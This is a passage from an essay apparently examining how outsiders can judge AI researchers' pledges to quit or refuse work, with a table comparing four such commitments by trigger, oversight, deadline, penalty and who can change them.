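He planned to talk regularly to former colleagues and other people outside the companies. He was also open in principle to letting a committee of friends decide whether his work was harmful and press him to quit, but he thought this would be difficult. One commenter publicly urged him, as a friend, to leave. He had drafted a list of conditions for quitting but did not publish it, and he did not mention a penalty for staying or a rule for changing his plans. An outsider could reasonably ask who will decide whether his team's work is meaningful, and what he will do after six months if it is not.

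The next table gives the answers for the four commitments described in earlier sections.

| Commitment | Can anyone check the trigger? | Who is watching? | What is promised, and by when? | What does breaking it cost? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Anthropic employee's conditions | Partly, for two of the four he published | Forum users, if they choose to | To quit, with no published deadline | His reputation; no known stake | Apparently he alone |
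| The 2018 pledge | Only in clear cases | Nobody appointed | Never to take part in or support autonomous weapons; nothing about resigning | Reputation, if anyone notices | No stated rule |
| Gao's pledge | Outside conversations, yes; whether a project is net positive, no | Outside contacts, who can criticise but not judge | To refuse some projects from the start; nothing about leaving | No stated penalty | No stated rule |
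| The May 2026 conditional pledge | Yes, if someone sets the numbers and verifies the signers | A website would count signers, but nobody would check who stopped | To stop capabilities work for at least K months, with no start date | Possibly colleagues' trust; no stated penalty | Signers could withdraw |

An outsider should also read the exact words, because signers may promise less than a summary suggests. Under the conditional pledge, as quoted in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a signer "will agree to walk away" from her work once enough others have signed. She could agree that day and still be working there a month later. The form for the 2018 pledge on the Future of Life Institute's website invites people to add their names "to express your support". Someone who filled it in quickly might take it for a petition, although the text above it contains a promise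 about the signer's own conduct.

Another participant in the discussion of Gao's pledge proposed that people worried about AI should promise never to seek jobs at frontier companies. Outsiders could check this promise far more easily than Gao's, because it depends on where a person works, not on what she thinks of her projects. She would also never have the shares and colleagues that make leaving difficult. But the promise is no use to someone who already works at one of these companies, or who thinks she can do more good inside.

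A person with a private list can answer most of the five questions without revealing it. She can say whether her triggers are events or judgements, who will read her explanation, how many days she has, how much she has staked and whose consent she needs to change the terms. If she can't, her list is probably still a set of intentions. An outsider who gets clear answers has to take the triggers on trust, but could ask one of her judges to confirm the rest.
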